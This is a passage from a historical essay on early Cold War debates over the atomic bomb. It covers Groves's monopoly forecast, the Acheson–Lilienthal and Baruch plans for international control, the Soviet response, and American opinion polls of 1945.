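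Clifford and Elsey concluded that Moscow regularly broke its agreements and hoped to set up communist governments in as many countries as possible. They also believed it was using the American Communist Party to influence US politics. Nuremberg Media's *Harry Truman Receives Clifford Elsey Report* (2021) adds that Clifford and Elsey wanted more nuclear weapons and more troops. Unlike Kennan in his telegram, they warned specifically against a ban on atomic weapons, because a ban would reduce American strength greatly and Soviet strength only moderately.

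A list of broken agreements is weak evidence about agreements in general, since it leaves out the ones that were kept. Stalin agreed with Churchill in October 1944 to leave Greece to the British, and he largely did so, even while British troops fought Greek communists that winter. But he broke his promise of free elections in Poland. The difference suggests he kept agreements when they suited him or when the other side could enforce them.

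The Soviet evidence mostly supports the sceptics of international control of the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of it. He had committed himself to building a bomb by late August 1945, opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract secrets from the Americans. None of this shows what he would have done if Roosevelt had approached him in 1944, before the bomb existed.

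Truman had all the copies of the Clifford–Elsey report locked away, so it shows his advisers' views rather than government policy. Kennan's telegram had not settled policy either. According to an essay in The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the administration wavered between confrontation and collaboration during 1946. The view that the Soviet Union was the threat became declared policy in March 1947, when Truman asked Congress to help Greece and Turkey.

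### How long the American lead would last

People who said America could stay ahead sometimes meant that it would remain the only country with the bomb, and sometimes that it would have more and better bombs than any other. Groves predicted a continued monopoly, estimating that other countries would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the wartime project, expected them to need about three or four.

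Groves based his number partly on how much the American project had cost and how badly the war had damaged the Soviet economy. In a 1948 magazine article he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Groves also thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use the poor ore it had. He claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American purchasing trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output.

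Some of these reasons were weak even with the information then available. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a rough calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, so a dictator who wanted such a project badly enough could afford it. Soviet forces had also found uranium in Germany in 1945. The Soviet Union soon controlled mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and it used prisoners to mine low-grade ore at home.

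Secrecy protected Groves's estimate from people who could have corrected it. On 15 August 1945, according to State Department records, Truman ordered his departments to release nothing about the bomb's design or production without his specific approval. Groves had already divided the project so that most people knew only about their own part. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American bomb programme, believed the Soviet Union could get enough ore, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. Groves could also reply to anyone who disagreed that they lacked his information.

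Groves could not cite the uranium purchases in public, so outsiders could not examine his best argument for a long monopoly on the bomb or notice that it depended on the Soviet Union having no other source of uranium. Truman's belief in such a monopoly came directly from Groves. Groves also supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was made, to justify the project's cost and set limits on what scientists could discuss. The Soviet secret police later printed 30,000 copies of the report in translation.

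Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued over secrecy, but neither relied on the twenty-year figure. Acheson told Truman in September 1945 that secrecy was futile and dangerous because scientists everywhere already knew the theory. He also warned, according to the archive summary *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), that Moscow would see itself as shut out if America developed the bomb with only Britain and Canada. *Pages 69-71 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023) summarizes a memorandum in which the Joint Chiefs replied to this kind of argument. They expected other countries to need only "several years", but still wanted to keep the secrets until there was some agreement on control. They wrote that giving the secrets away first would look weak and would not make Moscow less suspicious.

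The advocates of American strength disagreed about whether Soviet science was backward. In October 1945 Irving Langmuir of General Electric told Congress that it was advancing quickly. A digest by the Soviet news agency TASS accused him of trying to scare Congress and complained about claims that the Soviet Union might overtake American science within twenty years. Groves described the Soviet Union as too clumsy to build a bomb, while Langmuir thought it might pull ahead, but either description could justify more American research.

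The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date, and the CIA issued another estimate of the state of Soviet atomic weapons on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Truman announced the test three days later, after American aircraft had picked up the fallout. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Without spies, the first test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still much closer to the scientists' estimate than to Groves's.

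The weaker prediction, that America would have more bombs, remained true through the 1950s. Oppenheimer later described the policy of those years as "Let us keep ahead" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and he thought it was no longer enough. When the monopoly ended, officials concluded that the Soviet Union had become more dangerous, and the people who had expected the monopoly to last were not discredited. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, refers to a "greatly intensified" Soviet threat in the extract that the Nuclear Museum reproduces.

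### What the bomb protected

Groves argued that the bomb would protect the United States before anyone had tested one. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, he wrote that if the country kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and world peace more likely. The argument became more specific after the war, when the United States was sending its soldiers home and the Soviet army in Europe was much larger than any force that could oppose it. Atomic bombs seemed the cheapest way to make up the difference.

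But the United States had hardly any bombs in the first years. In January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that 98 bombs would be available, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and the bases in the plan had no equipment for storing or loading them. The planners did not know the number because Groves and his staff kept it from them. Truman did not know it either until Lilienthal told him in 1947, more than a year into a policy that relied on the bomb for protection, and he was visibly shocked.

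It is harder to say whether even a larger arsenal would have changed Soviet behaviour. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make Molotov more flexible, but it did not. Holloway interprets the Soviet evidence as showing that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look frightened. In 1948 he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin although only the United States had the bomb. He never attacked Western Europe, but nobody has found a plan for such an attack, so it is uncertain how much the bomb deterred him.

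### Suspicion of the scientists and the peace campaigns

Anyone who believed that the Soviet Union was the threat could accuse people who said the bomb was the threat of being naive about Moscow or working for it. They could then dismiss the argument about the bomb without answering it.

The first public scandal came in early February 1946, when the American press reported on a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about it. Canada detained suspects on 15 February. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the confidential source for the American stories, though the leak could also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. The stories increased support for the May–Johnson bill, which proposed a strong role for the military. Truman, who had favoured civilian control, no longer spoke up for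 it. Some scientists also became more cautious about international control after hearing rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate Oak Ridge.

The espionage was real. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the project in Canada, confessed to giving Soviet agents information and small samples of uranium. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos, each gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Nunn May said he had seen his spying as "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". This must have been especially damaging to the scientists' movement, because it sounded very like the movement's own appeal. Officials had good reason to check who had access to secrets, but much less reason to treat an argument for international control as a sign of disloyalty,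 since the movement made its case in public and its leaders insisted that there was no great secret to give away.

In August 1946 Kennan told the State Department that the scientists were politically naive. He said that when he explained things to them he felt like someone who "shatters the pure ideals of tender youth". He did not doubt their loyalty, and naivety was a milder charge, but a department that believed him had little reason to ask them about anything except physics.

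Edward Condon, who faced the more serious charge, had been scientific adviser to the Senate committee that wrote the civilian-control bill. *Statement of Maj. Gen. L. R. Groves, United States Army* lists him as present when Groves testified before the committee. In March 1948, when Condon was director of the National Bureau of Standards, the House committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It offered no evidence that he had given away secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer, but he faced further inquiries for years.

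In October 1947 Szilard asked the Attorney General for permission to send Stalin a letter, because the Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments. The government refused, so he published the letter, *To Stalin*, in the *Bulletin*. He proposed that Stalin speak to the American people by radio about once a month, describe a complete postwar settlement, and let the American president address the Russian people just as often. Stalin could make his offer conditional on acceptance of the whole settlement, so that generosity on one point would not weaken his position in later bargaining.

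The editors expected readers to accuse Szilard, and atomic scientists in general, of favouring the Soviet Union. They answered that he had the practical concern that no policy of containment could permanently stop such a large country from challenging the rest of the world. Szilard reported that supporters of the administration and left-wing critics had both asked why he had not written to Truman. The supporters thought he was giving Stalin too much credit, and the critics thought he was blaming Stalin too much. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard in early 1948 but never did.

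Some military leaders thought public knowledge of the bomb's effects was dangerous. A Joint Chiefs report from these years warned against "impressing on our own democratic peoples the horrors of future wars" while people in police states remained unaware of them. The Chiefs feared that only the democracies would lose their will to fight. This was a serious concern, since Stalin could control what his citizens read, but accepting it would have meant leaving Americans ignorant of what their own government was preparing for.

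The peace movement's link to Moscow became much closer in March 1950, when a Soviet-backed committee of peace campaigners met in Stockholm and called for a complete ban on atomic weapons under strict international control. The committee declared that the first government to use them would be a war criminal. The organizers of this Stockholm Appeal claimed about 500 million signatures, including those of almost every adult in the Soviet Union. The appeal suited Soviet strategy because the United States planned to use atomic bombs early in a European war, while the Soviet Union had a large army. Activists were still collecting signatures when North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval.

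Acheson, by now Secretary of State, called the appeal a propaganda trick. The Justice Department indicted the historian W. E. B. Du Bois, whose organization had circulated the appeal in America, for failing to register as a foreign agent. A judge acquitted him in November 1951. Many people in France and Italy probably signed because they were afraid of the bomb. But the Soviet government had adopted the language of people who saw the bomb itself as the threat, while it was building its own bombs. After that, Americans who used the same language first had to show that they were not speaking for Moscow.

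### How the two framings combined

Few people held either view in pure form. The two framings combined in three main ways. It helps to ask whether each speaker would accept limits on his own country's bombs if the rival accepted them too.

Some people believed the bomb was dangerous only in the rival's hands. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, where Oak Ridge produced uranium for the bomb, is hard to place in this group. In September 1945, he described the bomb in terms any of the Chicago scientists could have used. He called it probably "the greatest foe of peace" ever known and predicted that if other nations got the formula, each would improve its own bomb and want a war to prove it was the best (McKellar, 1945, *Excerpts of Letter from Senator Kenneth McKellar to President Harry Truman*).

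McKellar concluded that the United States was the "only safe trustee" of the formula because it wanted no other nation's territory. He wanted to withhold the formula even from Britain and Canada, so his fear extended beyond the Soviet Union. But he exempted his own country and would not have accepted limits on American bombs. In terms of policy, his letter belongs with the framing that treated the rival as the threat, despite its language.

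Others thought the bomb was so dangerous that the Soviet Union had to be forced to accept international control of it. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, held this view from 1945 to 1948. He believed that once several countries had atomic bombs, a war would probably destroy civilization, and that only a world authority with a monopoly of such weapons could prevent it. He expected Stalin to refuse to join, so he wanted the United States to use its few years of advantage to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it stayed out, and he hoped the threat would be enough.

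Russell is difficult to classify because his aim was international control of the bomb but his method was to threaten the Soviet Union. Unlike McKellar, he wanted American bombs to pass to the world authority as well. But in a letter of May 1948 he wrote that war with Russia would be "worth while" even if the Soviet army first overran Western Europe, and that communism had to be wiped out. By then his hostility to the Soviet system shaped his position as much as his fear of the bomb did. He also did not know how few bombs the United States had in 1946, when his threat would have depended on them.

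Russell's plan could work only while the Soviet Union had no bomb. Once it had its own arsenal, threatening war put Britain and America at risk of destruction too. During the 1950s Russell became one of the best-known campaigners for nuclear disarmament. He now opposed threats from either side, out of the same fear of the weapon that had earlier led him to favour threatening Moscow.

A person could also see the Soviet Union as a lasting enemy and still want joint limits on nuclear weapons. This did not require trusting the Soviet government or expecting it to change, as long as each side could check that the other was keeping to the limits. The arms control treaties of 1963 to 1972 rested largely on this view.

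## The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans for international control

In 1946 the American government tried to design limits on atomic energy that rivals who distrusted each other could verify. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Americans needed a proposal to bring to it. On 7 January Byrnes appointed a committee chaired by Dean Acheson that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among the five.

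In March the consultants finished the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Byrnes wrote in the foreword that he was publishing it "not as a statement of policy".

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first studied the obvious plan of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, and they unanimously rejected it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains that a country making fuel for power stations does much the same work as a country making bombs. Both mine and refine uranium, then enrich it or use reactors to turn some of it into plutonium. If governments could legally do this themselves, inspectors would have to work out what they meant to do with the product.

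The consultants cited an estimate that one national enrichment plant using diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check the staff as well as the instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few good scientists would want a job looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own might fail to recognize a new process. The consultants thought Americans would resent inspections as much as anyone.

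The consultants worried even more about suspicion. A government that doubted its neighbour's word would have a reason to start a secret programme, even if the neighbour was honest. They believed that as long as nations competed in dangerous atomic work, no police system could cope with the resulting fear.

### What the authority would own

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do all the mining and refining. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and research atomic explosives. This could work only because, as far as anyone knew, nobody could make a bomb without uranium.

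Nations and private companies could do the safer work. They could make radioactive materials for medicine and run small research reactors under licence, according to Atomic Archive's chapter on the authority's functions. Later they could run power stations on fuel leased from the authority.

International ownership made cheating easier to recognize. If the authority's geologists found a government running a uranium mine, the mine itself would violate the consultants' plan, whatever its purpose, whereas under a ban enforced by inspection the government could claim that the ore was for a power station. The consultants admitted that a government might hide one mine or plant, but they thought it could not hide everything it needed to build an arsenal.

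The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. In 1946 the only large plants were in the United States, so other governments had to rely on American good intentions or build their own. The authority would not be able to defend a plant against its host country, and the consultants expected each plant to have a token guard at most. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have similar plants on theirs. The consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to prepare (chapter on organization, Atomic Archive).

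This arrangement had something in common with deterrence. No country would have bombs, but each great power would have the means to make them within reach, and fear of the others' response would discourage it from trying. The weakness was that the arrangement depended on a quick response. A government that spent six months arguing over whether an act counted as a seizure would have lost much of its protection.

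### The belief in denatured fuel

The consultants hoped to make the leased fuel safe by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element differ in their nuclei but behave the same way chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. In the chapter on safe and dangerous activities (Atomic Archive), the consultants wrote that denatured uranium or plutonium would still work in a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

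Secrecy rules prevented the report from explaining how denaturing worked, and the public made too much of the method. Time called the passage on it the "heart & soul" of the report. Groves then assembled twelve of the project's leading scientists and engineers, including Oppenheimer, to discuss it. Their statement, a press release of 9 April in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), was more cautious. It said that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But if the country might already have a hidden plant, nobody should count on denaturing to delay it by even a year. Some denatured materials could also still make a weaker bomb.

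The idea was largely sound for uranium. Uranium with a low share of the explosive isotope cannot be made into a practical bomb without further enrichment, and most nuclear power stations now run on such fuel. But the idea was wrong for plutonium, because the added isotope makes a bomb harder to design and may reduce its yield but does not prevent an explosion. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made from reactor-grade plutonium. If governments had adopted the plan, the authority would eventually have had to take plutonium-fuelled power stations out of national hands or guard them much more closely. It would then have needed more of the intrusive inspection the consultants had been trying to avoid.

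### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, who was 75, largely because senators trusted him. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick". Baruch kept the international authority but thought the consultants had neglected enforcement. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister and the commission's first chairman, quotes Baruch's demand for "an international law with teeth in it". Baruch wanted the treaty to set punishments for violations and to let no country veto those punishments.

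Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action by the Council. Acheson thought Baruch's clause removing this veto for treaty violations would add nothing useful and would give Moscow a reason to refuse. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a Security Council vote could not make that decision easier.

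Gromyko presented the Soviet plan five days after Baruch spoke. It began with a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and left control to later discussion.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko | Fear expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The authority owns or leases uranium mines and owns plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns or manages all dangerous activities | Nations keep their mines and plants | American plans: the weapon, since the rule binds every country |
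| Inspection | Ore surveys and visits to licensed reactors | Similar, with guaranteed access | None at first; a committee studies control | American plans: both the weapon and a cheating rival |
| Order of steps | Uranium first; negotiators settle the rest | Control must work before America gives up its bombs | Ban and destruction first, control later | The rival, in both countries' plans |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment | Veto remains | The rival, in Baruch's and Gromyko's plans |
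| Punishment | No fixed penalties; a seizure warns others to act | Treaty sets penalties | Each state punishes violators under its own laws | Baruch: mainly the rival |
| American bombs | America gives them up at an unspecified stage | America stops making them and disposes of its stock once control works | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking force | End result: the weapon. Timing: the rival |

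Baruch's clause restricting the veto applied to all five permanent members, but the United States could expect most members to vote with it and would seldom need a veto, while the Soviet Union had little else to protect it. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) gives the American majority as a reason for Soviet opposition.

Gromyko's plan was worded as if the bomb itself were the threat. It called for a general ban and named no enemy. But in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so the plan would have required it to destroy them within months and left it no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

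### Who would give up what first

The consultants said little about timing, because they thought it would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work. They insisted only that the authority begin with raw materials (section on the transition, Atomic Archive). In the letter that sent their work to Byrnes, Acheson (1946, *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*) suggested at least four points at which the United States would release information. The table lists these points alongside the transfer of mines and plants, with what would happen if one side left after each stage.

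| Stage reached | The United States has given | The Soviet Union has given | If Moscow then withdraws | If Washington then withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Theory needed to judge the proposals | Nothing secret | Its bomb may come up to a year sooner; America keeps its bombs and plants | Moscow has lost nothing |
| 2. Authority controls uranium | Most remaining scientific knowledge, and control of its ore | Access for surveyors, knowledge of its ore, and control of its mines | It has the science and can retake its mines; America still has bombs | America has bombs and knows where Soviet ore is; the Soviet project has lost time |
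| 3. Authority runs production plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the know-how to run them | Any plants of its own | It can seize local plants but needs a year or more to arm | America can seize plants too, and may still have bombs |
| 4. Authority controls explosives | Its bombs, Los Alamos and bomb designs | Any weapons work | Both need about a year to arm | Both need about a year, but America has more experience |

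The Soviet Union would have been most exposed when the authority took over uranium. National mining would be illegal from then on, so a Soviet bomb project would lose its supply of ore. The United States could still have bombs. Acheson told Byrnes that the plan did not require the United States to stop making them when the authority opened, and that the United States would decide when to stop. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position".

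In his July letter to Truman, Wallace attacked this part of the plan. He argued that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of how far their atomic research had advanced and of how much uranium and thorium they had. In his view, they would have to reveal both at once, and the United States would then decide whether to proceed while still holding bombs, factories, bombers and overseas bases. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", and he warned that the talks were heading for deadlock.

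When the letter became public in September, Baruch protested that Wallace had misunderstood him. He said the treaty would set the stages in advance, so the United States could not stop whenever it liked. This was a fair answer to the charge that the United States would decide everything at its own discretion, but it did not address the point about the two cards, because even a fixed schedule could require the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. However, the United States would also have to disclose scientific information, which it could not take back.

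Each government proposed an order of steps in which the other took the larger risk first. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had no bombs three months after the treaty took force, while the Soviet Union would not have had to admit any inspectors. If Moscow had then withdrawn, it would have lost nothing and kept everything secret. The Americans would still have had their plants and experience, but they might not have learned of a Soviet bomb until it exploded.

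### The talks and the votes

On 24 July Gromyko told a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals. Nuremberg.media wrongly places the speech in the Security Council. The United States had tested an atomic bomb at Bikini on 1 July, and it tested a second there the day after Gromyko's speech. Soviet newspapers asked why a country that wanted to abolish the bomb was working to improve it.

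The scientists reached more agreement than the diplomats. That autumn the commission's scientific committee, which included Soviet and Polish members, unanimously reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The committee did not say whether governments would accept what control required.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of December, when Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands would leave the commission. The commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported the same result in a cable home that evening. According to the cable, Gromyko objected that the report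 did not place control under the Security Council, would in effect revise the Charter's rule on the veto, and did not put the ban on atomic weapons first.

Atomic Archive dates the vote to 31 December. Its description of the talks as a debate in which "neither side budged an inch" is a little too strong. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, and Kihss notes that Molotov had already endorsed this. In June 1947 the Soviet government also offered periodic inspection of declared plants, and in 1948 it proposed that the ban and the control system take effect together. It never accepted international ownership, and the majority considered its inspection proposals far too weak.

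The Soviet Union did not veto the Baruch Plan in 1946, though many accounts say it did. No country had a veto in the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Soviet Union did not vote against the report there. The record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) shows that the veto came on 22 June 1948, when the Council voted on an American resolution to approve the commission's three reports. Nine members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine voted against. The resolution failed because the Soviet Union was a permanent member, and the Canadian delegate called this a veto.

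At the same meeting the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, argued the Soviet case that the Americans wanted to control things, when the danger came from the people who gave orders to make and drop bombs. He imagined Chicago deciding to stop the slaughter of cattle, and its butchers replying that the city must first control the ore used to make their knives. The comparison was funny but weak, because a secret bomb programme might threaten another country and secret cattle slaughter could not. He had a stronger point when he complained that no UN expert could visit an American weapons plant, so other delegations had to take much of the technical evidence on trust.

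The General Assembly supported the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 on 4 November 1948, according to a chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organization. The vote had no practical effect, because a control system without the Soviet Union would have left out the country that Washington feared.

### Whether the American offer was sincere

Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* (January 1947) called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Some officials continued to see the plan similarly. Representative Clement Zablocki's foreword to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, described the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. The strongest evidence that the plan was sincere is that the US government publicly offered to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. If Stalin had accepted,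 withdrawing the offer would have been very embarrassing.

Many later historians have been more sceptical. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required for an agreement. In *The Winning Weapon*, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most detailed and reliable history of the subject, Gregg Herken stresses the influence of people who thought the monopoly would last and saw no reason to give it up for little in return. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid*, treats the plan as part of a longer American effort to stay ahead in atomic weapons while denying them to others. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko go furthest, arguing in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that after the spy scandal of early 1946 Truman's government no longer wanted international control and offered terms it expected Stalin to refuse so that he would take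 the blame.

Truman's private comments to Baruch suggest that he was hedging. On 7 June he approved Baruch's position on punishment, and remarked that the Second World War might never have happened if other powers had backed Stimson against Japan over Manchuria in 1931. On 10 July he wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Baruch's public proposal also put control before disarmament, so the letter does not show that Truman wanted the talks to fail. But if Truman meant to wait until he was sure, he might have waited indefinitely.

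Senior military commanders, whom Baruch had asked for advice in May, also wanted to wait. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, replied in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief* that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspectors had tested a system of control and found that it worked. He wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to authorize atomic retaliation, with no veto in such cases. General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, wrote that American possession of the bomb deterred aggression and that the country could not yet limit its ability to make or use it.

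American officials had different motives. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal wanted the plan to succeed. Groves expected a long American monopoly, but he signed the letter recommending the plan because it did not commit the country to stop making bombs on any date. Baruch seems to have wanted an agreement, but only on terms that would protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. If so, it pushed for a vote that December more to create a good public record than to get a treaty.

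The evidence best supports the view that the Baruch Plan began as a cautious offer and became more useful as propaganda as the talks went on. It is harder to show that Truman intended it as propaganda from the start. He would have offered much the same terms whether he wanted to keep American bombs until control was certain or wanted Stalin to refuse, so the terms don't reveal his intent. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, so we don't know what he would have done if it had.

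The disagreement affects how far we can say the American government had accepted that the bomb was the threat. If making a formal proposal counts as adopting this framing, the government adopted it through Baruch's plan. But Congress and the army were acting on fear of the Soviet Union. In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing even information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. American factories kept making bombs throughout the talks.

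### Stalin's response

Stalin was already building a bomb when Baruch presented his plan. The documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, though the two men did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

Stalin played down the bomb in public. He told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. In October he told an American news agency that strong international control was necessary. But his programme shows how seriously he took the weapon. On 25 December, five days before the vote in New York, Igor Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor, in Moscow.

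In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway argues that Stalin saw the American monopoly as a threat to the balance of power and intended to end it by building his own bomb. Baruch's plan would have stopped that project, let foreigners into the Soviet Union and put Soviet uranium under a body in which he expected the Americans to have a majority. Even after the plan was fully carried out, the United States would have been the only country whose engineers had built a bomb.

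Stalin's government may still have considered the bomb's danger to everyone. Soviet diplomats asked for a ban that would have removed the danger they could see, the American bombs. It was sensible for a country without bombs to want the only country that had them to disarm. But a government that wanted to ban all bombs, including its own future ones, would have had to let others check its compliance, and Stalin would not allow nearly enough checking. Nothing in Soviet records suggests that milder American terms would have changed his mind, though Washington never tested this by offering them.

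### Whether failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They point to conflicting interests around the world, different expectations of an agreement, and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. One can test this judgement by imagining each obstacle removed in turn and asking whether the others would still have prevented a treaty.

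The judgement is convincing for the plan as it stood in June 1946. If Baruch had dropped his demand on the veto, Moscow would still have objected to international ownership and to the order of steps. If the Americans had promised to destroy their bombs on a fixed date, Stalin would still have had to stop his own programme and open his territory. If Stalin had agreed to both, Truman would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, at a time when Congress was tightening control over atomic secrets.

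It is less convincing for the whole period from 1944, because the obstacles were not independent. Stalin expanded his programme in response to Hiroshima. American officials became less willing to share information after they learned of Soviet spying, and Soviet leaders had become more suspicious because the Americans had kept the bomb secret from an ally. An early change might have weakened several obstacles together. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this was a single episode that one large shock could have altered, and that historians have done much less work on the Soviet side.

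Oppenheimer also put only part of the blame on Moscow. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes a January 1948 article in which Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" but not the whole of it. He thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, instead of relying on a UN commission with little diplomatic power. Bohr and Stimson had advised something similar before the talks began.

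A signed treaty might also have failed later for technical reasons. The consultants had based their plan on uranium being scarce, but Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling every mine was no longer practical. The authority would have had to watch many more places just as scientists were learning that denatured plutonium could still explode.

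## What the American public believed about the bomb and about Russia

By the time the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan, pollsters had been asking Americans about the bomb for sixteen months. Most people accepted part of each framing. They thought atomic bombs could kill most of the world's city dwellers in another war, and they did not trust the Soviet government. They liked the idea of an international agreement as long as the United States did not have to give anything up first. Few of them worried much about the bomb.

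### The polls of 1945

*The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson 1946) compiles the results that the main polling organizations released in the last three months of 1945. The table shows the most useful ones by release date, which could be some weeks after the interviews. It also includes an October poll on an agreement never to use the bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite.

| Poll | Question, shortened | Result |
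|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 27 October | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making bombs, or should the United States keep it? | Keep it 71%; Security Council 17%; no opinion 12% |
| Gallup, 27 October | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Others will 65%; can keep it 22%; no opinion 13% |
| October | Should the great powers and other countries agree never to use atomic bombs in war? | Yes 67% |
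| National Opinion Research Center, 24 November | For defence, should the country rely on making better bombs, or on the world organization to stop anyone using them? | World organization 48%; better bombs 43%; undecided 9% |
| *Fortune*, 30 November | How long before another country develops a bomb without American help? | Five years or less 66%; longer 12%; never 5%; don't know 18% |
| National Opinion Research Center, 8 December | How much danger is there of atomic bombs being used against the United States within 25 years? | Very real 59%; slight 24%; none 10%; undecided 7% |

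Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September about 90 per cent expected other countries to have the bomb soon. The gap between that and Gallup's 65 per cent may come partly from how pollsters counted people with no opinion. In the *Fortune* poll, 77 per cent of the whole sample, but more than 90 per cent of those who gave an answer, expected another country to build a bomb eventually.

Americans were afraid of the bomb but also glad to have it. In December, 83 per cent saw a very real danger that another world war would kill most city people on earth. But 52 per cent were glad that scientists had discovered the bomb, against 34 per cent who wished they had not. In October, 47 per cent thought the discovery had made another world war less likely, and only 18 per cent thought it more likely. The scientists had convinced most people of the danger, but many of those people still believed that the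 bomb helped prevent war.

### Why the answers seem to conflict

Most Americans wanted to keep the secret of how to build the bomb, even though they expected other countries to discover it. These views were consistent, since someone who expects a rival to build a bomb in five years can still refuse to help it build one sooner.

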